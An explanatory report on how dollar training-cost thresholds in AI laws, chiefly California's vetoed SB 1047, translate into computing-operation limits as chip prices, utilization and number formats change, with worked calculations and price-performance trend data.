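# Dollar training-cost thresholds in AI laws and the changing price of computing

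## How a dollar figure sets a limit on computing power

Some AI laws and bills cover a model only if the computing used to train it would cost more than a fixed sum, usually $100 million. This training-cost threshold is meant to cover the few very large models and exempt the rest. But the amount of computing that $100 million buys changes as chips get faster and the companies that rent them out raise or lower their prices, so the legal limit on computing power can change without an amendment to the law.

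### Training runs and operations

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it while a computer adjusts the parameters to improve its output. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. Developers make many experimental runs before the final training run, which produces the model they release.

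Computers train AI models by doing additions and multiplications. A single arithmetic step is an operation, or FLOP (short for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers usually store numbers with a decimal point). The total number of operations in a training run is its training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. A legal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's speed corresponds to the speedometer reading. Heim and Koessler use the example of the A100, an older Nvidia AI chip with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (10^20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros).

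Some laws set an operations limit, a threshold stated directly as a number of computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to notify the government above 10^26, until President Trump revoked it. A single A100 chip would need about ten thousand years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers use many thousands of chips at once.

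A developer can work out the total in two ways. The first is to multiply the model's number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on) and then by six, which gives the rough training compute for the common type of language model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, applies this formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, and gets 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is about 6% lower than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count.

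The second way starts from the machines, and it is the one that leads to dollars. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, writes it as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the rated speed of one chip and U the utilization, meaning the share of that rated speed that the run achieves. The Commission accepts any method of estimating, provided the developer believes the answer is right to within 30%. That is a wide margin.

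### From operations to dollars

AI chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which cloud companies rent out by the hour. One chip used for one hour is a GPU-hour, so a thousand chips running for ten hours use 10,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $20,000. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives the same formula for the cost of a training run at rental prices, multiplying training time by the number of chips and the cloud price.

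A cost test is a legal threshold that uses a dollar figure of this kind. The figure need not be what the developer paid. Epoch AI points out that a cloud price includes the cloud company's profit as well as hardware, electricity and maintenance, so it tends to overstate the cost to a firm that owns its chips. A law can still use market rental prices as a common measure, as California's SB 1047 did in 2024, so that two developers with identical training runs are assigned the same cost whatever they paid.

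To turn the dollar figure into operations, one more quantity is necessary: the price of compute, here in dollars per 10^18 operations actually carried out. Call it p, and call the law's dollar figure T. Then

C = T / p

and C is the compute equivalent of the dollar figure, the number of operations (in units of 10^18) that the money buys on a given date. If p falls by half, C doubles. The formula is no more complicated than working out how much petrol $50 buys, except that nobody posts the price of compute on a sign. It has to come from the rental price, the chip's speed and the utilization.

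### The H100 as an example

For example, a training run might use Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that developers have used for many large runs, and 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits.

The rated speed needs some care. NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOPS for the H100 in its 16-bit formats (a teraFLOPS is 10^12 operations a second), with an asterisk. In a copy of the data sheet from NVIDIA (2023) the corresponding footnote reads "With sparsity". Sparsity is a technique that sets half the parameters in each small block to zero, so that the chip can skip them, and NVIDIA (2022) explains that it doubles the standard speed. A run that doesn't use the trick gets half the headline number, about 989 × 10^12 operations a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such chips, calls this a recurring source of confusion and puts the H100 at about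 990 without sparsity. (NVIDIA's list does contain the number 989, but in the row for a different number format, so anyone who copies it from there has the right figure by luck.)

No training run keeps its chips at full speed. They wait for data to arrive from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's paper on its 2024 models, is a good guide to what a big run achieves: *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38% to 43% on between 8,192 and 16,384 H100s. So 40% is a reasonable round number, and

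989 × 10^12 operations a second × 3,600 seconds × 0.40 = 1.42 × 10^18 operations per GPU-hour.

Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a round number used for illustration. The price of compute is then $2 / 1.42, or about $1.40 per 10^18 operations. Dividing $100 million by $1.40 gives 71 million units of 10^18, so the compute equivalent of $100 million is 7.1 × 10^25 operations. At the same price, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million.

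At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million pays for 50 million GPU-hours. Running 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would use up those hours in a little over four months. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months.

### The break-even price

At a price of $1 per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations, because $100 million is 10^8 dollars and 10^8 × 10^18 = 10^26. It buys more operations if the price is lower and fewer if the price is higher.

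This holds for any chip. What differs from chip to chip is the hourly rent that corresponds to it, and for the H100 at 40% utilization that is $1.42. Change the assumptions and the break-even rent changes quite a lot:

| Chip and arithmetic | Rated speed (10^12 operations a second) | Utilization | Operations per GPU-hour | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 20% | 0.71 × 10^18 | $0.71 |
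| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 40% | 1.42 × 10^18 | $1.42 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 56% | 1.99 × 10^18 | $1.99 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 40% | 2.85 × 10^18 | $2.85 |
| B300, 16-bit | 2,250 | 21% | 1.70 × 10^18 | $1.70 |
| GB200, 16-bit, per GPU | 2,500 | 40% | 3.60 × 10^18 | $3.60 |

The 20% is the bottom of the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues consider typical. The 56% comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose much smaller training runs used 128 H100s. The last two rows cover newer Nvidia chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the B300 figures, including a utilization of only 21% after the run had stabilized, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives the GB200's speed from Nvidia's specifications. The 40% for the GB200 and for the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic is an assumption.

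The amount of computing in a GPU-hour varies by chip, so an hourly rent means little without the name of the chip. A GB200 at $3.60 an hour and an H100 at $1.42 provide the same amount of computing per dollar if both run at 40% of peak speed. Even the slow B300 run performed more operations per GPU-hour than an H100 does at 40%, because the B300's peak speed is so much higher.

Utilization can also change whether a training run crosses a cost threshold, but not whether it crosses an operations threshold. Suppose two developers each train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations on H100s at $2 an hour. At 40% utilization, the first needs $112 million worth of GPU-hours, while the second, at 56%, needs $80 million. An operations limit treats the two runs identically. A $100 million cost test that values the hours each developer used covers only the less efficient run, although the models may be equally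 capable. Such inefficiency is ordinary. The Beam run, for example, took time to get back up to speed after each restart, which lowered its average utilization from 21% to 18% while the developer still occupied the chips.

According to NVIDIA, the H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit would therefore reach an operations limit in half the time at the same hourly cost, provided utilization stays the same, which is not guaranteed.

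### When a law has both tests

A law can combine an operations limit with a cost test, and its scope then depends on whether a model must meet both or only one. SB 1047 required both more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million; the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* prints the "AND" in capitals.

Suppose a run uses X operations. It passes the cost test when X is greater than C, the compute equivalent of the dollar figure. It passes the operations limit when X is greater than 10^26. If the law demands both, X has to exceed whichever of the two numbers is larger. If either is enough, X only has to exceed the smaller. For the H100 at 40%:

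| Rent per hour | What $100 million buys | Line if the law requires both | Line if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1.42 × 10^26 | 1.42 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.42 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| $3.00 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^25 |

If a law joins the two tests with "and", it never covers runs below 10^26 operations. The dollar figure has no effect while computing is expensive, because any run above 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million anyway. Once the price of computing falls below the break-even, the dollar figure raises the threshold, and the law no longer covers some runs above 10^26. If a law joins the tests with "or", it covers every run above 10^26 operations at any price. The dollar figure sets a lower threshold while computing is expensive, but as the price falls, the threshold rises until it reaches 10^26 and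 stays there.

### Why the price drops out against the largest runs

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to a larger number of operations. Whether this weakens a cost test depends on the test's purpose. If the purpose is to cover the largest training runs of the day, the relevant measure is how far those runs exceed the threshold.

Let F be the number of operations in the largest run, in the same units of 10^18, and K the cost of that run at market prices. The run's cost is its operations times the price of compute, so K = p × F. The line is C = T / p, as before. Divide one by the other:

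F / C = F × p / T = K / T

The price of computing does not affect how many times over the limit the largest run is. That ratio equals the run's cost divided by the law's dollar figure. If a developer spends $1 billion on a run, the law's threshold is $100 million, and H100s rent for $2 an hour, the run gets 7.1 × 10^26 operations and the limit is 7.1 × 10^25. If the rent halves, the run gets 1.42 × 10^27 operations and the limit rises to 1.42 × 10^26, so the run is still ten times the limit.

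Prices still affect whether a particular model crosses the threshold. If the rent halves and the developer repeats the same run, the cost falls to $500 million, which is only five times the threshold. After enough halvings, that run would fall below it. The effect of cheaper computing therefore depends on whether developers keep the savings or spend them on bigger runs. Historically, they have spent more than the savings on bigger runs. Epoch AI estimates that, for AI systems from 2009 to 2022, training compute grew about fivefold a year, while price-performance (a chip's speed divided by its purchase price) grew about a third a year. Together, these rates imply that costs grew nearly fourfold a year; fitting the cost estimates directly gave a little over threefold. For the largest systems, though, Epoch AI found growth of only about 1.6-fold a year, based on 25 systems and with wide error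 bars.

This result holds only if the largest run and the threshold are measured at the same market price. If a developer with its own chips gets computing at half the market rate, a run that cost it $1 billion counts as $2 billion under a test based on rental prices, which is twenty times the threshold instead of ten. In a law with both a dollar test and a computing test, the result also holds only while the dollar figure determines the threshold.

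A limit set only in operations stays at 10^26 while the cost of reaching it falls, so, as Heim and Koessler warn, a growing number of less wealthy developers come under the law. A cost test spares them because its threshold stays at $100 million. But Heim and Koessler also give a reason to lower the operations limit over time, which is that better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations. A cost test does the opposite, raising the number of operations a developer can use before the law applies whenever computing gets cheaper. That is acceptable to someone who wants the law to follow the biggest spenders, but someone worried about what a model can do, regardless of who trained it or how cheaply, has good reason to object.

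## 2024: California's $100 million test in SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Developers of the models the bill covered would have had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care that it did not cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The definition of covered models did not mention training cost at first, and it changed several times before the Legislature passed the bill in late August.

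### The trigger before the dollar figure

The version of the bill that the Senate considered in April covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as those models on commonly used benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

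SB 1047 took its general computing threshold from Executive Order 14110, a 2023 federal order, as Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, notes in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The order demanded much less than the bill of developers above that threshold. They had to tell the government about their models and show how they had tested them, according to *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. Clark adds that the order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mostly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 attached safety duties and penalties to the general threshold.

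The capability test was the bill's own addition. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and thought the bill a good-faith effort, describes it in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* as performance "similar or greater to what that would buy you in 2024". Because the standard is fixed at 2024 abilities, the test covers smaller runs each year as better training methods let developers reach those abilities with fewer operations. If the operations needed halved annually from 10^26 in 2024 (a made-up rate), the bill would have covered a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and one of 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. Without the year, the comparison would be with whatever a 10^26 run could produce at the time, so the standard would rise as training methods improved.

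The status of the 2024 reference in the bill is unclear. According to a footnote in the Senate committee's analysis, the words "in 2024" remained in one paragraph of the definition because of a drafting mistake, and Wiener had agreed to remove them. Mowshowitz still included the 2024 reference when he described the trigger in June.

After the Senate vote in May, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* that there was a third way for a model to be covered. A model with fewer operations and lower benchmark scores could still qualify if it had "similar general capability", and he said nobody knew what that phrase meant. He also pointed out that the Frontier Model Division, the regulator the bill would create, was to issue guidance on thresholds and benchmarks by July 2026 and could conceivably use it to widen its own reach. A developer could at least count a planned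 model's operations, but would have to guess before training whether the model would turn out to be "similar" to another one.

### What 10^26 operations cost in March 2024

Clark published his estimates in March 2024, before the bill contained a dollar figure. He wanted to know how much a developer could spend before reaching the American or the European limit.

His main case is the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, which he chose because some leading developers had already trained models that way. He rounds the chip's speed to 2,000 × 10^12 operations a second and assumes 40% utilization and a rent of $2 an hour, a price that already includes a bulk discount. Then

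2,000 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per GPU-hour,

so 10^26 operations take 34.7 million GPU-hours and cost $69.4 million. For 10^25, the EU's limit, the cost is $6.94 million.

Clark then multiplies by 1.5 to allow for time lost to bugs and broken machines, which brings the totals to $104 million and $10.4 million. He also estimates that 10^26 operations on the older A100 would cost $119 million before any such allowance, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, 60% utilization and a price of $0.80 an hour per chip. He bases the 60% figure on what he calls "anecdata".

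The table compares his figures with the earlier 16-bit H100 example, which uses the same rent and utilization as his main case. The last column and the A100's cost for 10^25 are calculated from the other figures.

| Chip and arithmetic | Rent per hour | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations | What $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit, 40% | $2.00 | $6.9 million | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
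| The same, with Clark's 1.5 allowance | $2.00 | $10.4 million | $104 million | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| A100, 16-bit, 60% | $0.80 | $11.9 million | $119 million | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| H100, 16-bit, 40% | $2.00 | $14.0 million | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 |

The estimated training cost for the same chip at the same rent is therefore $69 million or $140 million, depending only on the number format. The A100 estimate also depends on utilization, and would be $178 million at 40% instead of 60%.

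Still, the middle of this range is close to $100 million. Clark concluded from this that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single run by then, while many companies had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, the French developer Mistral. He expected the EU to regulate far more companies than it had planned for. In early 2024, a limit of 10^26 operations and a limit of $100 million would have covered roughly the same handful of developers, though they would not necessarily continue to do so.

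### The June amendment

On June 5, 2024, Wiener amended the bill to remove the capability test. The bill now covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices.

Two weeks later, a committee of the Assembly, the lower house, revised the wording. The June 5 text required the developer to assess the cost "at the time of training". The committee's version, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), used the price at the start of training. This was a sensible change because the first duties applied before training began, and a developer needed to know by then whether it had any. It also meant that a rise in the price of renting computing power halfway through a four-month run would not bring the run under the law.

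The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses of the California Legislature passed kept both tests. It based the cost of the computing on average cloud rental prices when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

The formula used market prices, so a developer's actual spending was irrelevant, but the bill did not define an average market price. Cloud companies charge different rates for different chips, and less for long contracts than for short ones, and the bill did not specify whose prices to average. It also did not address number formats or wasted time. These omissions matter because adding Clark's extra 50% moves his main case from below the limit to above it.

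The developer assessed the cost, and the bill required only that it do so "reasonably." This discretion would hardly matter for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, which costs well over $300 million in every row of the table above. But a developer planning a run just above 10^26 operations could estimate a cost above or below $100 million, depending on which defensible assumptions it chose.

The bill used the market price of computing in two more places. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation, calculated at average market prices. For a training run just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million. The April version had based the penalty on the cost of developing the model,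 excluding labor, and Mowshowitz welcomed the change because it kept developers from understating their costs through creative accounting. The bill also required cloud companies to check the identity and plans of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, so a change in rental prices for computing would have changed which customers they had to check.

### The limit for fine-tuning

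Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data. The bill needed a rule for when someone who fine-tuned another company's model became responsible for the result.

The June 5 text set the fine-tuning threshold at 25% of the operations used to train the original model. The Assembly committee replaced this with a flat 3 × 10^25 operations, but acknowledged that the number might be far too high. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or very roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of that amount. A model's original developer would therefore have stayed responsible for it even after other people had tampered with it extensively.

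By August the Legislature had also added a dollar threshold for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The fine-tuning thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million have a break-even price of 33 cents per 10^18 operations, compared with $1 for the main thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. Even at Clark's lowest price, about 69 cents, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $21 million, more than twice the dollar threshold. H100 rents would have had to drop to about 47 cents an hour, for 16-bit training at 40% utilization, before the $10 million threshold made any difference. The fine-tuning limit was therefore much better protected against falling prices than the main one, though there is no sign that anybody intended this.

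The added dollar figure also seems to have created a gap. The bill made the original developer answerable for "derivatives" of its model, and its final version defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, which is the ordinary case. The committee's June version did not have this gap because it had no dollar figure in this clause.

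### An agency that could change only one of the two numbers

The Assembly committee expected the bill's limits on training operations to go out of date, because they could prove too high or too low. Training might become so efficient that a model trained with 10^25 operations could cause a critical harm. Or models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless, and it would then make little sense to test them rigorously once there were 10^27 and 10^28 models.

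The final bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to update both operations limits by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency had to consider the computing used for models that experts had identified as dangerous, similar limits in federal law, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. If it missed the deadline, the limits would stay at 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 operations.

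It could not change the dollar figures, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out. The Assembly committee offered the reassurance that only the Legislature could change the $100 million threshold. But in July the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) told clients that, while the dollar figure was fixed, the amount of computing it bought would probably rise.

Because the bill covered a model only if it met both the operations test and the dollar test, the agency could always raise the effective limit but could lower it only so far. In the committee's example, models trained with 10^25 operations turn out to be dangerous. The agency could have reduced the operations limit to 10^25, but a run of that size cost $7 million to $14 million on the estimates above, far below the $100 million needed for coverage. With 16-bit H100 training at $2 an hour, the effective limit could have fallen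 from 10^26 to no lower than 7.1 × 10^25. At Clark's lowest price, $100 million already bought 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the operations limit would have had no effect.

The committee anticipated part of this. It concluded in its analysis that the Legislature might have to pass another law to change the dollar figure if the cost of a 10^26-operation training run fell below $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of critical harms.

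### The inflation clause

Starting January 1, 2026, the state was to adjust the dollar figures for inflation every year, rounding to the nearest $100. The adjustment would follow the change in the annual California Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers over the year ending the previous December 31.

Nobody ever made this adjustment because the bill was vetoed, but the official data for it exist. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Consumer Price Index (1955-2026)* (2026) gives annual figures and figures for individual months. The clause refers to the "annual" index, so the natural reading compares the annual figure for 2025 with that for 2024. But "annual period ending on December 31" could also mean comparing the December figures for those two years.

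| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Change | $100 million becomes | $10 million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual index | 341.951 | 352.508 | +3.09% | $103,087,300 | $10,308,700 |
| December index | 344.295 | 355.343 | +3.21% | $103,208,900 | $10,320,900 |

The difference is about $120,000, which no developer of a $100 million model would notice. (The 2025 data have a hole in them. The federal government shut down that autumn, and the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Important Notice Regarding the Publication of the California Consumer Price Index* (2025) explains that federal statisticians could not collect prices for October. The department still published an annual figure.)

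The clause's first adjustment would have covered only one year's change in the index, leaving out inflation before 2025. This omission would have had very little effect. The index rose 0.42% between June 2024, when the $100 million figure entered the bill, and December 2024. If the clause is read as using the December index, the threshold would have stayed about $420,000 too low permanently. If it is read as using the annual index, there would have been no shortfall, because the 2024 annual index is slightly below the index for June 2024.

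A second adjustment would have been due in January 2027. The index rose 3.4% from June 2025 to June 2026, and if the change for the whole of 2026 were the same, the limit would reach about $106.6 million.

The first inflation adjustment would have raised the number of operations allowed under the limit by 3%. Hardware improvements also raise that number each year, by much more. A consumer price index tracks prices such as rent, food and petrol, so it can rise while computing gets cheaper. Adjusting by it keeps the limit at the same level of real spending, which suits a law that sorts developers by wealth. If a law were meant to hold the number of operations steady, the dollar figure would have to fall whenever the price of computing fell.

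### The argument over the change

Wiener had from the beginning presented the bill as one for big developers. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, promised that the duties would not apply to startups with "less potent models". The $100 million threshold could guarantee this exemption, which the original trigger could not do for long. After the threshold was added, the supporters' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, could state that the vast majority of startups were not covered, and the Assembly committee could dismiss the fear of ruinous costs for small companies.

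Ball had distrusted limits set only in operations since policymakers first took them up. Like Heim and Koessler, he argues that these limits cover more and more of the industry as computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers then have to raise them, but Ball says this leads to the opposite problem, because developers also learn to do more with less computing. He notes that 18 months after GPT-4's launch, some models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4, which he says has 1.8 trillion, on important benchmarks.

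Writing after the veto, he recognized that the later versions of SB 1047 had dealt with the first problem, because the cost test "effectively raises the compute threshold over time". The test did not address the second problem. He thought the bill would probably not have covered OpenAI's new o1 models, which get better answers by using more computing on each question after training.

Some critics kept raising the first objection after the amendment had answered it. Techdirt's *SB 1047* lists the $100 million test and then warns that better hardware could bring smaller developers under the law. That could not have happened, because the law did not cover a developer that spent less than $100 million at market prices, however many operations it got for the money.

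In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, was asked whether the $100 million amendment solved the problem. He replied that nobody had defined a training cost. He asked whether it included data purchases, researchers' salaries, earlier runs, the human feedback used to improve a model's behavior, or the cost of a base model that somebody else trained. The bill resolved several of these questions by counting only the cost of computing power, which rules out data purchases and salaries, and by setting a separate rule for fine-tuning someone else's model. Midha's point about earlier runs is fair, because the bill referred to the computing power used to train "a model" and left the developer to decide whether a failed or experimental run belonged to that model or another.

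Months before Ball's post, Mowshowitz objected to the amendment from the opposite side. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he calls the change from "or" to "and" the Big Flip. He complains that the law would now get weaker over time instead of stronger, because the same money buys more operations and each operation produces more ability, and these two effects multiply.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the two designs diverge. In it, the price of compute starts at $1 per 10^18 operations and falls by a quarter each year, better methods halve the operations needed for a given ability, and there is no inflation.

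| Years after 2024 | Original trigger: smallest run covered | Its cost | June text: smallest run covered | Its cost | Operations needed in 2024 for the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | $100 million | 1 × 10^26 | $100 million | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | $38 million | 1.3 × 10^26 | $100 million | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | $14 million | 1.8 × 10^26 | $100 million | 7.1 × 10^26 |

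The last column applies to the June text. On these assumptions, after two years a developer could build a model as capable as one from a 7 × 10^26 run in 2024 and still be only at the law's threshold. Under the original trigger, the law would by then cover a startup with $14 million. A legislator in 2024 might not have chosen either outcome.

Mowshowitz also predicted that the weakening would begin in 2024. He wrote in June that the cost of 10^26 operations seemed likely to drop below $100 million within the year. He relied on Clark's estimates, which he quotes as $70 million for H100s and $110 million for A100s (Clark's own A100 figure is $119 million). Clark also expected Nvidia's next chip, the B100, to make computing much cheaper. Whether the prediction came true depends on how the cost is calculated. In 8-bit arithmetic, and without an allowance for failures, 10^26 operations already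 cost less than $100 million when he wrote. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, H100 rents first had to fall from $2 to $1.42 an hour.

Mowshowitz still thought the amendment might matter little in practice. He expected the largest models to soon use far more computing than $100 million could buy. Anyone training a $100 million model in 2026 would be following developers who had already trained bigger ones. Under the existing bill, such a follower could claim a "limited duty exemption" by declaring that its model had no dangerous abilities and wouldn't come close to having any. Being outside the law altogether would save it some paperwork. He also thought the amendment would help in arguments over the bill, because a company spending over $100 million on one model could hardly present itself as a struggling small business.

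The first part of this argument holds up well as long as the biggest developers keep spending more. The second part held for about two weeks. On June 18 the Assembly committee proposed removing the limited duty exemption, partly because it required developers to vouch for a model that did not exist yet, and the final bill did not contain it. Without the exemption, a developer just above the threshold had to write a safety plan and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year, while one just below it had no duties as the developer of a covered model. These duties went beyond paperwork, so the position of the threshold mattered more than it had when Mowshowitz played it down.

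It is also only partly reassuring that bigger models came first, because the largest developer's precautions bind only that developer. A dangerous ability is presumably still dangerous when a fifth or a tenth company has it, and by then a cost test may no longer cover those companies.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the key question was whether to base the threshold on "the cost and number of computations" a model needs or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of both.

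He preferred the second for two reasons, one implying that the bill covered too little and the other that it covered too much. By looking only at the most expensive and largest models, he wrote, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

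Newsom did not discuss whether $100 million was the right threshold or how its meaning would change with the price of computing. He wrote that any framework had to "keep pace with the technology itself", which could be read as a criticism of a fixed dollar figure, but he was referring to the whole approach and did not propose a better number. Raising or lowering the threshold would not have met his objection, because a regulator cannot tell from a model's training cost what it can do or who is using it.

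He said California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and promised to work with the Legislature on another law. That law, SB 53, kept a computing threshold and imposed its fullest duties only on developers that also had, in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, "over $500 million in annual revenues".

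## 2023 to 2025: how much more computing $100 million bought

People arguing over SB 1047 assumed that $100 million would buy more computing every year. The drift is the size of that yearly gain, and measurements of it can start from what companies pay either to buy AI chips or to rent them. Purchase and rental prices moved quite differently between 2023 and 2025. The data on purchase prices are better, but SB 1047 used rental prices.

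### What chip buyers got for a dollar

In a 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated how much computing performance buyers got for each dollar they spent on AI chips, quarter by quarter, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The study covers 24 chips. They include Nvidia's A100, its H100 and the newer GB200 and GB300 (the Blackwell generation), as well as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 and chips from AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter,

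performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units of chip i sold) / Σ (price of chip i × units of chip i sold)

where Σ means a sum over all the chips. Performance here is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. Each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent about $32 billion on GB300s, which offered 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. They spent $15.5 billion on GB200s, at 1.76 times, and only $0.6 billion on H100s and the closely related H200s. Adding the other chips brings the average for the quarter to about 2.3.

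Fitting a steady growth rate to the twelve quarters gives 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. In nominal dollars, which ignore inflation, the rate is 45%. But the growth was anything but steady, as the quarterly averages calculated from Epoch AI's spending figures show:

| Quarter | Performance per dollar after inflation (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 |
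|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Epoch AI puts the growth at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and at roughly a doubling each year after that, as Blackwell chips took over. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. By the last quarter of 2025 growth had slowed again, to 2.5% over three months. Not one quarter grew at anything close to 49% a year, so the figure is a fair summary of the period and a poor description of any part of it. (Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives 40% a year.)

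Little of the gain came from price cuts on existing chips. Epoch AI prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. It holds the price of each other chip constant, so its figures exclude any later discounts on those chips.

It also counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, without the profit that an outside customer would also pay for. That makes the chips look like better value than they would be on the open market, but it doesn't seem to explain the growth. For the A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 alone, performance per dollar rose from 0.75 to 2.13 between the first quarter and the last, or about 46% a year.

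### Slower growth over longer periods

Estimates for longer periods show slower improvement. *Trends in GPU price-performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2022) found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It rose faster for the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and more slowly for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and Epoch AI's announcement of its chip database gives an improvement of 30% a year for leading AI chips.

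| Chips measured | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs in the 2022 study | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 33% |
| GPUs common in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 40% |
| Best-value GPU of each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 26% |
| Successive generations of AI chips | since the early 2010s | about 2.5 years | 32% |
| AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 49% |

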